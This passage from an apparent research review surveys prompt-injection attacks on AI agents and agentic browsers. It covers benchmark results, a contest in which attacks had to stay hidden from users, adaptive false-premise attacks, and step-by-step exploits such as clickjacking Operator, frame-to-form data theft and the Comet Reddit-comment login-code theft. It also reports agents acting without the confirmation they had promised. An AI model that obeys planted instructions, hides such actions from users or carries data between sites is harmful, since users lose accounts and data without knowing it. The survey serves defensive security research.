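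Operator's score depends on a vigilant user. The agent paused for confirmation before critical actions and when it suspected an injection, and the researchers assumed the user would then stop the attack. When they let Operator continue as if an inattentive user had approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%. Real users probably fall between these two cases. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts presumably concerned harmless actions, so the figure doesn't show how many people would approve an attack, but it suggests that approving becomes a habit.

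Rates of data theft in 2025 were low partly because agents attempted some attacks but weren't capable enough to complete them. No agent stole a file through the forum or the file-sharing service, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases. Theft took several steps, such as finding a file, copying its contents and posting them, whereas an agent could delete a folder with one command.

Liao and colleagues later tried newer models on the 50 tests that had worked best for the attacker, this time starting each agent at the beginning of the user's task. Attacks succeeded in 50% of these tests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed to reach the planted text in 15 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom got lost, and attacks against it succeeded in 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the planted text every time, recognised the attack in 25 tests and carried it out in the other 25. Opus 4.5 was easier to exploit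 than its predecessors because it navigated better, and the success rate then fell with Opus 4.6 because it recognised more attacks. These rates are not estimates for the full set of 864 tests, since the researchers chose the 50 for their past success. The 50 also presumably include few attempts to steal data, which had rarely worked.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) puts the attacker's instructions in plain view on 306 web pages. The pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, where the instructions appear in pop-up advertisements, and Messenger and an email service, where they appear in messages. A person would usually notice them, but the scenario assumes that the user has left the agent to work alone. The attacker knows nothing about the user's request or the agent, but a pop-up on a news site is harder to arrange than a forum comment because the attacker would need access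 to the site's advertising. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

On the imitation Amazon pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's task in 31.7% of cases when it ran in Anthropic's computer-use framework, and in every case when it ran in Browser Use, an open-source framework. Cao and colleagues credit the protections that Anthropic had added to its framework. Those protections can explain only part of the difference, because the two frameworks were tested on different cases, and many of the cases for Anthropic's framework required access to local files. On Messenger, attacks also succeeded more often in Anthropic's framework (46.2%) than in Browser Use (16.7%). GPT-5, which ran only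 in Browser Use, completed the attacker's task at rates ranging from 50% for attacks by email to 96.5% for those on the Amazon and BBC pages. A warning in the system prompt lowered some rates and raised others.

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary of them. A user who asks for replies has already authorised the agent to write and send messages, so an instruction to send one more fits the task. These results give some experimental support to the vendors' advice to keep requests narrow.

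### Attacks that also had to stay hidden

Neither team checked whether the user would have noticed anything wrong. A public competition in 2026 added that check, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and with several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers hid from the participants.

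The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call software tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The contestant controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Contestants had unrealistic advantages. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to make the agent take, down to details such as the identifier of an email. A real attacker would have to discover these things first. Contestants could also write as many drafts as they liked before submitting one. Their main handicap was that the agent had only one turn, so they could not manipulate it gradually over several requests.

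Software checked whether each submission had made the agent take the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer to the user hid the attack. A submission had to pass both checks, except in nine scenarios that used only one. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The requirement to hide the attack lowered these figures considerably. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, and a little over half of those also passed the concealment check. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful runs passed it, which implies a rate of around 2% if harm alone had counted. There is a case for counting harm alone, because a user who learns of a theft afterwards has still lost the data, but an attack that the user never discovers can continue for longer and the victim will not report it.

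The rates also include every draft that a contestant tried and abandoned. Opus 4.5 looks less secure when the results are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. Contestants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. On average, 3.1% of attempts succeeded against agents that operated a screen, compared with 4.8% against tool-calling agents and 2.5% against coding agents. The rate for screen-based attacks varied widely by model, with 16.2% succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Opus 4.5. The rate for Opus 4.5 was nearly double its rate with ordinary tools.

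The organisers then collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of near-identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attackers can therefore reuse attacks that defeat a strong model against most other models, while practising on a weak model teaches them little about how to defeat a strong one.

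In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found a similar barrier for attacks written by software. Injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, but when the attacking program could query GPT-5 directly, it succeeded within four attempts in about 30% of cases. This suggests that protection depends partly on attackers being unable to query the target, but anyone can buy access to a commercial model.

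The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. It followed 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more resistant, but its test was also easier because no contestant had developed an attack against it.

### Newer models and attackers who learn

Two studies from late 2026 cover more recent models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents, which work by running commands, on 40 long tasks such as debugging software and setting up servers. The researchers planted 56 different attacks where an agent would come across them during the work, including in file names, configuration files, archives and the output of other programs. They kept the wording of each attack fixed and ran each combination of model, task and attack once. Across 26,220 runs with no added defence, the average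 success rate was 19.6%. GPT-5.4 followed 12.6% of the attacks, about half the 26.3% rate of the older GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had the highest rate, at 41.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that it resists attacks well. A spending limit cut off many of its runs, and an agent that stops early has less time to do harm. The headline rates also rely on the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model that tended to miss successful attacks that human reviewers caught. Software that checked for concrete evidence, such as altered credentials or stolen files, found rates of 11.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 19.6% for GPT-5.4, the latter more than one and a half times GPT-5.4's headline rate.

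Hardly any agent refused outright. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a prerequisite for the user's task, carried it out, and then finished the task. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who judged it only by its results would have seen nothing wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested added defences on a subset of attacks and tasks where five of the models were most vulnerable. Explicit instructions to ignore injections cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A similar warning helped much less on the imitation websites of Cao and colleagues. The models in Nguyen's test were mostly small, and the attackers could not adapt to the warning, so the benefit may not last against someone who rewrites a failed attack.

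In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built attack software that rewrites its attacks. They assumed that an agent would check whether an action serves the user's task, so the software plants false background information that makes a harmful action look necessary. In an early trial, an agent refused to run a script that deleted files. The researchers then added a fake error to a log and described the same script in a project's instructions as the fix, and the agent ran it.

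The finished program studies which files and pages the agent reads during normal work, then plants a false premise in one of them. If the agent refuses, the program records the stated reason and writes a new version that answers it. It can make up to three attempts. The researchers used it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment with simulated email, databases, web pages and other services. They defined 576 attack instances and checked the state of the environment after each run to see whether the attack had achieved its goal.

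A blunt malicious instruction failed in all 576 instances against each of the four models tested in this environment. The adaptive program's attacks succeeded in 21.4% of instances against GPT-5.4 and 17.2% against Claude Haiku 5.5. A multi-step attack that the researchers wrote by hand and never revised succeeded in 5.2% and 2.1%, respectively.

The program also exploited the agents' caution. One agent doubted that an email about replacing security keys was genuine and opened a link in it to check, but the visit itself was the attacker's goal. Another agent investigated a suspicious payment record by reading a confidential table of keys, and recognised the injection only after this unauthorised read. A "success" in this study can be anything from one visit to a web address to the theft of credentials, so the success rate is a poor guide to the average damage.

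Rong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a different set of 24 attack cases, taken from Liao and colleagues' forum tests, in which the agent works from screenshots. Anthropic's safeguards were on, including a check of each new screenshot for signs of injection. The adaptive attacks succeeded in four of the 24 cases (16.7%), but with so few cases, the result is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 36%. The safeguards also disrupted the users' tasks. Sonnet 5.5 completed only 41.7% of them overall, and none when the attack was blunt, because the service refused to continue after detecting a suspicious screenshot. An attacker may therefore be able to stop such an agent from working without hijacking it.

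These adaptive attacks all assume that the attacker knows what the user will ask for. When the researchers altered the goal of the user's task and chose the attack from past experience, without watching the agent respond, the success rate fell to 3.7%. With a randomly assigned task, it was 2.8%. Someone who plants text in a public review usually doesn't know the user's task. The higher rates apply better to an attacker who knows a victim's routine, such as a supplier who emails the same accounts department every month. A 3% success rate could still be worthwhile for an attacker, since running the full program against OpenClaw cost about ten cents per case.

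### What the vendors report

AI companies publish some test results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at its release. They choose the tests themselves, and they can test their own products with the safeguards on or off, which outsiders often cannot do.

In one set of browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the attacks with no safeguards beyond its own training, 7.6% with the safeguards from the original preview of the Chrome extension, and 1.4% with a new set. Three other models from 2025 followed between 12.0% and 13.8% without added safeguards and between 1.9% and 2.4% with the new set. The new safeguards mattered more than the choice among these models, since even the most vulnerable model with them followed far fewer attacks than the most resistant model without them.

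The 1.4% is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in the 100 attempts it had in each environment. That chance would have been about 76% if the attempts had been independent. They were not, so the real figure could be well below that.

Later models did better. Anthropic's article on containment reports that Claude Opus 4.7 held attacks to about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from Gray Swan called Agent Red Teaming. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) covers the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a separate Gray Swan test of indirect injection, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. (The 5.5% does not show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.7,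 because the two figures come from different benchmarks.)

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for cases the testers missed rather than choose at random. The 2.0% rate on the Gray Swan test is a reason to doubt that the problem has gone away for agents in general, whether or not it has in Anthropic's browser product.

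OpenAI has been more cautious in its public claims. In December 2025, when Atlas was still its main agentic browser, the company acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Outside tests by Nguyen and colleagues and by Rong and colleagues found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 clearly vulnerable in open-source agent programs. In the earlier experiment with swarms of attacking agents, attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded more often as the attackers' budget grew. None of these results is directly comparable with Anthropic's browser figures, since the agents, safeguards and attackers all differed.

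### A theft that began with the user

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran a phishing test on a colleague by emailing them a ready-made prompt and asking them to run it in Claude Code. The colleague did so. The prompt read like routine instructions for setting up a project, but one step told Claude to read a file of credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The team then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

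Anthropic classes this as a direct injection because the instruction reached the agent in the user's own request, although the user was the victim. The rate was so high because Anthropic's model-level defences compare an agent's actions with what the user wanted, and the user had, as far as any software could detect, asked for this. The company says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

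The 24 successes all came from one prompt, so the 96% rate shows how reliably that prompt worked and can't be generalized to similar prompts. The successes also show a limit of the low injection rates in system cards, which don't cover instructions that a user has been tricked into pasting. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions outside the model would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them.

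After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the thread could itself act as a prompt injection. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### One model, safe or unsafe

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much attack success rates can depend on the test's design. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company could reasonably be reassured by the first result if it wanted a coding assistant,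 but it would face a serious risk if it wanted an agent to work through a web portal all day.

The published results for Opus 4.5 show several causes of such differences at once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025) reports the model's scores on a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, for different numbers of attempts. The table lists them alongside results from the other tests of the model.

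| Source | Attack and setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Contestants who knew the conversation and the target action | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | The same contest | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
| Anthropic | Adaptive attacks on a browser agent, new safeguards on | Attacks | 1.4% |
| Anthropic | The same attacker, model only | Attacks | 8.0% |
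| The Decoder | Gray Swan's strong attacks | Success on one attempt | 4.7% |
| The Decoder | The same benchmark | Success within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| The Decoder | The same benchmark | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Liao and colleagues | Fixed attacks on a desktop agent | Tests, out of those that had worked best before | 83% |

The success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100 because the attacker had more chances. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate after 100 would have been about 99%, so some targets must have been much more resistant than others. The 4.7% figure may matter most to a user whose agent reads one hostile page, and the 63% figure to a vendor with millions of users.

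The choice of tests explains much of the 83%. Liao and colleagues used fixed text, which ought to favour the defender, but they used it on tests where it had already worked on other agents. By contrast, the 272,000 attempts in the first row's contest included beginners' experiments and every discarded draft, which lowered the average. The ranking of models can also change between tests. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models in the contest but the highest of any agent in the end-to-end tests, where several weaker models avoided harm because they failed to find the right page.

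A bare model and a finished product can also give different results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the same model, task and attack. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Not all of the reduction can be credited to the products, because models vary from run to run. In the public contest too, many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had succeeded against. An attacker targeting Claude Code would also write an attack for it instead of reusing one written for another program. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply a benchmark's success rate directly to a product.

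Almost all of these experiments used imitation websites or simulated accounts to avoid stealing real data. This probably exaggerates the danger in some ways, because the planted text is always there, the agent usually reads it, and no moderator removes it. On the live web, an attacker has to get the text onto a page that somebody's agent will visit while it has access to something worth stealing.

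Simulation can also make agents look safer than they are. A model may have learned to recognise a well-known benchmark, as Peters-Gill and colleagues suspected when Claude Fable 5 refused so many harmless tasks. A fixed set of pages leaves out most of the clutter of real sites, as well as any ordinary bugs in the browser or extension that an attacker could combine with an injection. Tests of finished browsers can catch some of these weaknesses, but they usually cover far fewer attacks.

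## Tests of products on sale and attacks found in the wild

Most benchmarks run an agent on imitation websites, often using software that isn't sold as a product. Some researchers have instead tested products on sale, and others have searched the public web for prompt injections that other people planted. The product tests show what a hijacked agent could reach in a real browser, but not how likely a hijacking is. The injections found on the web so far are mostly nuisance, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, and very few attempt theft.

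### The same-origin policy

Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading or changing content on another. An origin is roughly a single website (strictly, the combination of protocol, domain name and port in its address). The policy also applies within a page. Many pages contain iframes, which show content from other sites, such as advertisements, and the browser stops the code in the page and the code in the frame from reading or changing each other's content.

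The same-origin policy restricts the code on web pages, but not an agent that moves information between sites for the user. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this.

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame showing a sensitive page from another site.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
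3. The agent reads the attacker's text and also the contents of the frame, which the attacker's own code could not read.
4. The attacker's text tells the agent to enter its summary into a form on the page.
5. The form submits itself, and the contents of the frame go to the attacker.

The agent carries the data from one site to the other, so the browser never detects one site's code reading the other's content. This version of the attack is limited in practice because sites that hold secrets generally block other sites from embedding them, or don't recognise the user's login when embedded. The reverse is more worrying, because a hostile advertisement inside a webmail page could get the agent to read the surrounding mail and type it into the advertisement's form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that, in either direction, the same-origin policy becomes only as strong as the agent's resistance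 to prompt injection.

### What seven browsers allowed

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested the current versions of seven agentic browsers on a Mac in January and February 2026. They built simple pages about a person called Alice. The outer page said Alice liked cats, and a frame inside it said she liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. Similar pages tested whether the agents read other tabs, hidden text and passwords.

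The researchers recorded whether an agent ever did something, not how often. One success counted as a yes. If the first attempt failed, they tried at least three more times in new chats before recording a no. A no could therefore mean that the agent had no access, or only that its model declined each time.

| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeys instructions on the test page |
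|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode | After switching to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, using auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
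| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The safer browsers were also less capable. When the user presses a button, Firefox sends its chatbot the text of the outer page, without indicating that the page contains frames. Edge lets Copilot read other tabs without asking, but Copilot would not type into pages, so a hijacker could not have sent the data out through a form. Claude for Chrome had the widest powers. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, it could read a password that the screen showed only as dots. It was also the only agent that would run new code inside a page, including inside another site's frame. It can do this because it is a browser extension with permission to act on every site.

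The last column of the table comes from a very basic test. The page told agents to type one word into a text box and another into a password box, and the user asked the agent to do whatever the page said. This made the attack easier, since the user had practically authorised the instruction. But nobody had tried to disguise the instruction or make it persuasive, so a refusal is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a skilled attacker.

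The researchers completed the data theft on only one product, Atlas in Agent Mode with access to the user's logins, where it worked both from frame to page and from page to frame. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access that the attack needs, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them, and had not set out to develop sophisticated ones. In a related demonstration, text in a frame led Claude to alter the page around it, but only after the user had confirmed that it should follow the instruction. The University of Washington's news office says that four of the seven browsers create ways to bypass the policy. That fairly describes their access, but the data theft succeeded only on Atlas, which OpenAI has since retired.

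Atlas, Gemini and Comet had another weakness, which needed no injection. They drew on earlier chats about other websites when answering new questions. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals from many of the pages the researchers had visited. Suppose a user once opened a phishing page that imitated their bank and gave a false telephone number. An agent that recognised the fraud at the time might later give the number as the bank's own, because its memory no longer connects the number with that page. The researchers saw the agents mix information in a way that would make this possible, but did not carry out the full attack.

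### How the browser makers replied

The researchers told every vendor more than 60 days before they published. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and gave what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete, end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press. The university's later account says that Perplexity had by then declined the report as well, and still lists Anthropic and Firefox as not responding. (A question-and-answer page by Roesner and Kohlbrenner lists Firefox both as having declined and as having never replied, apparently by mistake.)

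OpenAI's reason probably doesn't contradict the paper's claim of a full proof of concept against Atlas. The paper describes the injection it used as "simplified". The test showed that data could cross from one site to another, but not that a realistic planted message would get past the model's defences. A company that receives many reports has some reason to require a complete attack. But the study mainly examined what the browser would still prevent if an injection succeeded, and a vendor that considers only complete attacks has no obvious way to accept such a finding.

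Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the research, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer browsers. But the test pages and prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the tests to check for bias.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the general finding. The researchers built a benchmark for the same problem and found that agentic browsers frequently broke the policy, both under attack and in ordinary use. The violations in ordinary use are not necessarily harmful, because a user who asks an agent to copy a flight time into a calendar wants data to move between sites. The researchers also added an enforcement mechanism to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and report that it kept the browser useful and slowed it only slightly. This is more encouraging than the University of Washington's view, a couple of months earlier, that there was no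 clear way to fix the problem without giving up capabilities, but the result comes from only one browser.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working exploits against agentic browsers, including some that steal data, and likewise recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The security company did not name the products because the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure.

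### An earlier test of Operator

Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) attacked OpenAI's Operator, a released agent, in a series of case studies for *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. They did not count failed attempts, so the cases show that certain attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

In one case, a user asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The only visible button was labelled for entering the blog, but the researchers had lined it up with a hidden element from another site. Operator clicked it, and the click submitted a simulated payment from the user's logged-in session without any request for confirmation. Attackers developed this technique, called clickjacking, long ago to trick people. It gets around the same-origin policy because the hostile page never reads the other site and only arranges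 for someone to click on it. The page contained no instruction that conflicted with the user's request, so a filter looking for planted commands would have had little to find.

A longer attack began with a forum post that looked like a helpful technical tip.

1. Operator followed a link in the post to a text editor that runs in the browser, and installed it as an app. This gave the editor access to local files.
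2. Following the post's advice, it saved two files in a system folder. Together they changed what the computer would do when someone opened a spreadsheet file.
3. It downloaded a harmless public spreadsheet and clicked on it, and the computer ran the attacker's command.

No single step looked especially dangerous, and the agent did not stop to ask. The command ran in OpenAI's isolated environment for Operator rather than on the user's machine, which limited the damage. OpenAI later strengthened that isolation, blocked access to sensitive folders and filtered the creation of files that could make lasting changes to the system.

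Some of the smaller tests resemble attacks an ordinary criminal might try. On a fake travel site, a commenter using the name "Booking" posted a link for reserving a cabin. Operator treated the comment as guidance, followed the link to a hostile site that asked for personal details, and prepared to continue. In another test, the user told the agent to fill in a form as soon as possible. The agent found a name and phone number in a local file, entered them, and sometimes submitted the form, although it had said it would ask for confirmation.

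The study's third main case is less convincing as an attack. Operator's model wrote its private reasoning to a file the user could see, but only after the researchers altered the program running the model. An outsider who can plant text on a web page normally cannot alter that program.

Jones and colleagues say that similar attacks worked on several other agents whose details are confidential. Readers can't check that claim, but the later browser tests make it plausible. OpenAI received all the findings privately and made changes in response, so it probably refused the University of Washington report because of the kind of evidence in it rather than a general unwillingness to hear from outsiders.

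### Counting planted instructions

In all these tests, the researchers played the attacker and owned the accounts at risk. Other researchers have searched the web for planted text to learn what real attackers do. The most careful count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), by Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues at CISPA, a German security research centre. Their sample was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, sites).

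The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. The search returned 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. After sorting the matches into groups and reviewing them by hand, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages (about one in every 124,000) across 285 hosts.

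They then looked for more examples in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The larger set is useful for studying what the instructions are meant to do, but not for estimating how common they are, because the researchers found the added examples by searching for pages that contained the phrases.

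The aims were mostly far from the thefts that benchmarks simulate. One instruction could have several.

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, nearly all by making it produce rubbish such as random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted text from reuse.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word.
- 1,521 tried to improve a reputation, by demanding favourable reviews, citations or recommendations.
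- 13 tried to extract data.

Another 2,632 were instructions for the system to abandon its task, with no clear purpose. Of the 13 attempts to obtain data, nine were for the system prompt and only four were for other secrets.

Site owners had planted 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who had supplied content such as job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar contributions from ordinary users, where an attacker would plant a hotel review containing malicious instructions. Many of the instructions therefore reflect a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained a planted instruction in that copy.

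Many of the instructions would also never reach a browser agent. About half of the full collection was in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. A crawler may read these headers, but an agent working from screenshots will not. In the University of Washington tests, even hidden text within the page reached only Atlas and Claude.

This method gives a minimum count because it misses instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. It also cannot detect the false data described earlier, which contains no command. Common Crawl leaves out most pages that require a login, and a hostile site could show its instruction only to AI agents while sending an ordinary page to the archive's crawler. Attackers who want to steal something have good reasons to use these less visible methods or to email the victim, so the 13 cases probably understate theft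 more than they understate pranks.

### What Google and the security firms found

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for common injection phrases and published its findings in April 2026. Its Gemini model classified each match by purpose, and people then reviewed the results. Google found jokes, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and attempts to drive AI systems away, including one that sent them to a page of text that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

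Google reported a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. Google's findings support Khodayari and Acharya's description of the web, but they are only a partial check because both studies relied on the same archive and missed much of the same material. For instance, Google excluded most social media and planned to study it separately.

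Security companies, which sell protection against such attacks, have found more alarming examples. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 13 examples from its own monitoring data in March 2026. The most elaborate was an advertisement for supposedly military sunglasses, with a fake discount and fake comments. Its page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, hidden by methods that included invisible text, encoding and several languages. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal.

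Unit 42 concludes that criminals are using prompt injection as a weapon. The sunglasses page supports this, but the statistics are weaker evidence than they look. Unit 42 reports that the aim was to destroy data in 14.2% of its detections and only to produce irrelevant output in 28.6%, but it doesn't say how many detections there were. It also rates severity by the attacker's intent, regardless of whether the attempt could work. A hidden comment instructing any AI that reads it to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even though a browser agent normally has no database to delete. Monitoring data is also biased, since it depends on what the company's systems encounter and flag.

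Forcepoint, another security company, published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples from the company's search of public websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, the codes that give software access to paid services. The ten examples show that people are attempting these attacks, but not how often. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both companies' reports and described the web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents. Such traps are still rare, at one page in 124,000.

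Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that Zscaler, which also sells security products, found two campaigns in which attackers first manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages. One campaign imitated software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Many attacks in benchmarks skip the step of getting an agent to the page and assume that it reads the planted text. The two campaigns are better evidence of serious intent than thousands of requests for random numbers, though they are little evidence of how widespread such attacks are.

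### From planted text to a harmed user

Accounts of these findings often fail to distinguish between someone planting an instruction, an agent obeying it, and a user being harmed. Sewani, for example, writes that an agent that reads a poisoned page carries out its instructions as legitimate commands. Agents sometimes do this, but finding a poisoned page does not show that any agent obeyed it.

Khodayari and Acharya directly tested whether models follow planted instructions, though they did not test complete agents. They took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The commercial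 models followed the instruction in five of 800 runs. Some of the rates were low because long pages overloaded the models before they could answer, not because the models resisted the instruction. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway.

These models had no tools, so a model that obeyed an injected instruction could write a strange summary but could not send someone's email to a stranger. The test also used instructions already on the web, most of them crude, while some benchmarks use attacks that researchers wrote to succeed. That difference explains much of the gap between the 1.6% rate in this test and the far higher success rates in those benchmarks.

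There is less evidence from deployed products. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the sunglasses page succeeding against a working advertisement checker. None of the reports from Unit 42, Google, and Khodayari and Acharya documents anyone losing data or money because an agent followed a planted instruction.

The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there are none. A victim may see only a sensible summary from the agent. Jones and colleagues warn that the websites involved record the agent's actions as the user's own. A later investigation may therefore find nothing unusual. Searching web pages for planted instructions cannot show whether an attack succeeded, because a page does not record what its visitors' agents did next. The companies that run the agents could find out more easily, by checking whether their agents visited known hostile pages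 and what happened afterwards. Google runs a browser agent and also searches for planted instructions, but its April report covers only the pages.

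## Case reports from single products, from discovery to fix

A case report follows one flaw in one product from its discovery to the vendor's response. It proves that an attack worked on a real product at least once and usually gives dates, but seldom records how often the attack failed. The six cases below had very different outcomes. OpenAI fixed one flaw in four days, Perplexity needed two patches and almost four months for another, and Anthropic closed one report within an hour and later reversed that decision. Nearly all the dates come from the people who reported the flaws.

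### A Reddit comment and a stolen login code

Brave was developing an agent for its web browser when one of its engineers, Artem Chaikin, examined Comet, the agentic browser sold by the AI search company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that took over a user's Perplexity account.

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and hides the planted text behind a spoiler tag, which conceals it until a reader clicks.
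2. A user opens the page and presses Comet's button for summarising it. Comet gives the page to its model without separating the comment from the user's request.
3. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
4. It starts a new login with that email address. To do so, it uses a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treats as a separate site, so the user's existing login does not get in the way. Perplexity emails a one-time code to the user.
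5. The agent opens the user's Gmail, which is already signed in, and reads the code. It then posts the code and the email address as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The demonstrated attack took over one account, but the agent could have read other mail or visited any other site where the user was signed in. The data left through a public Reddit reply, so a filter that blocked unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the leak.

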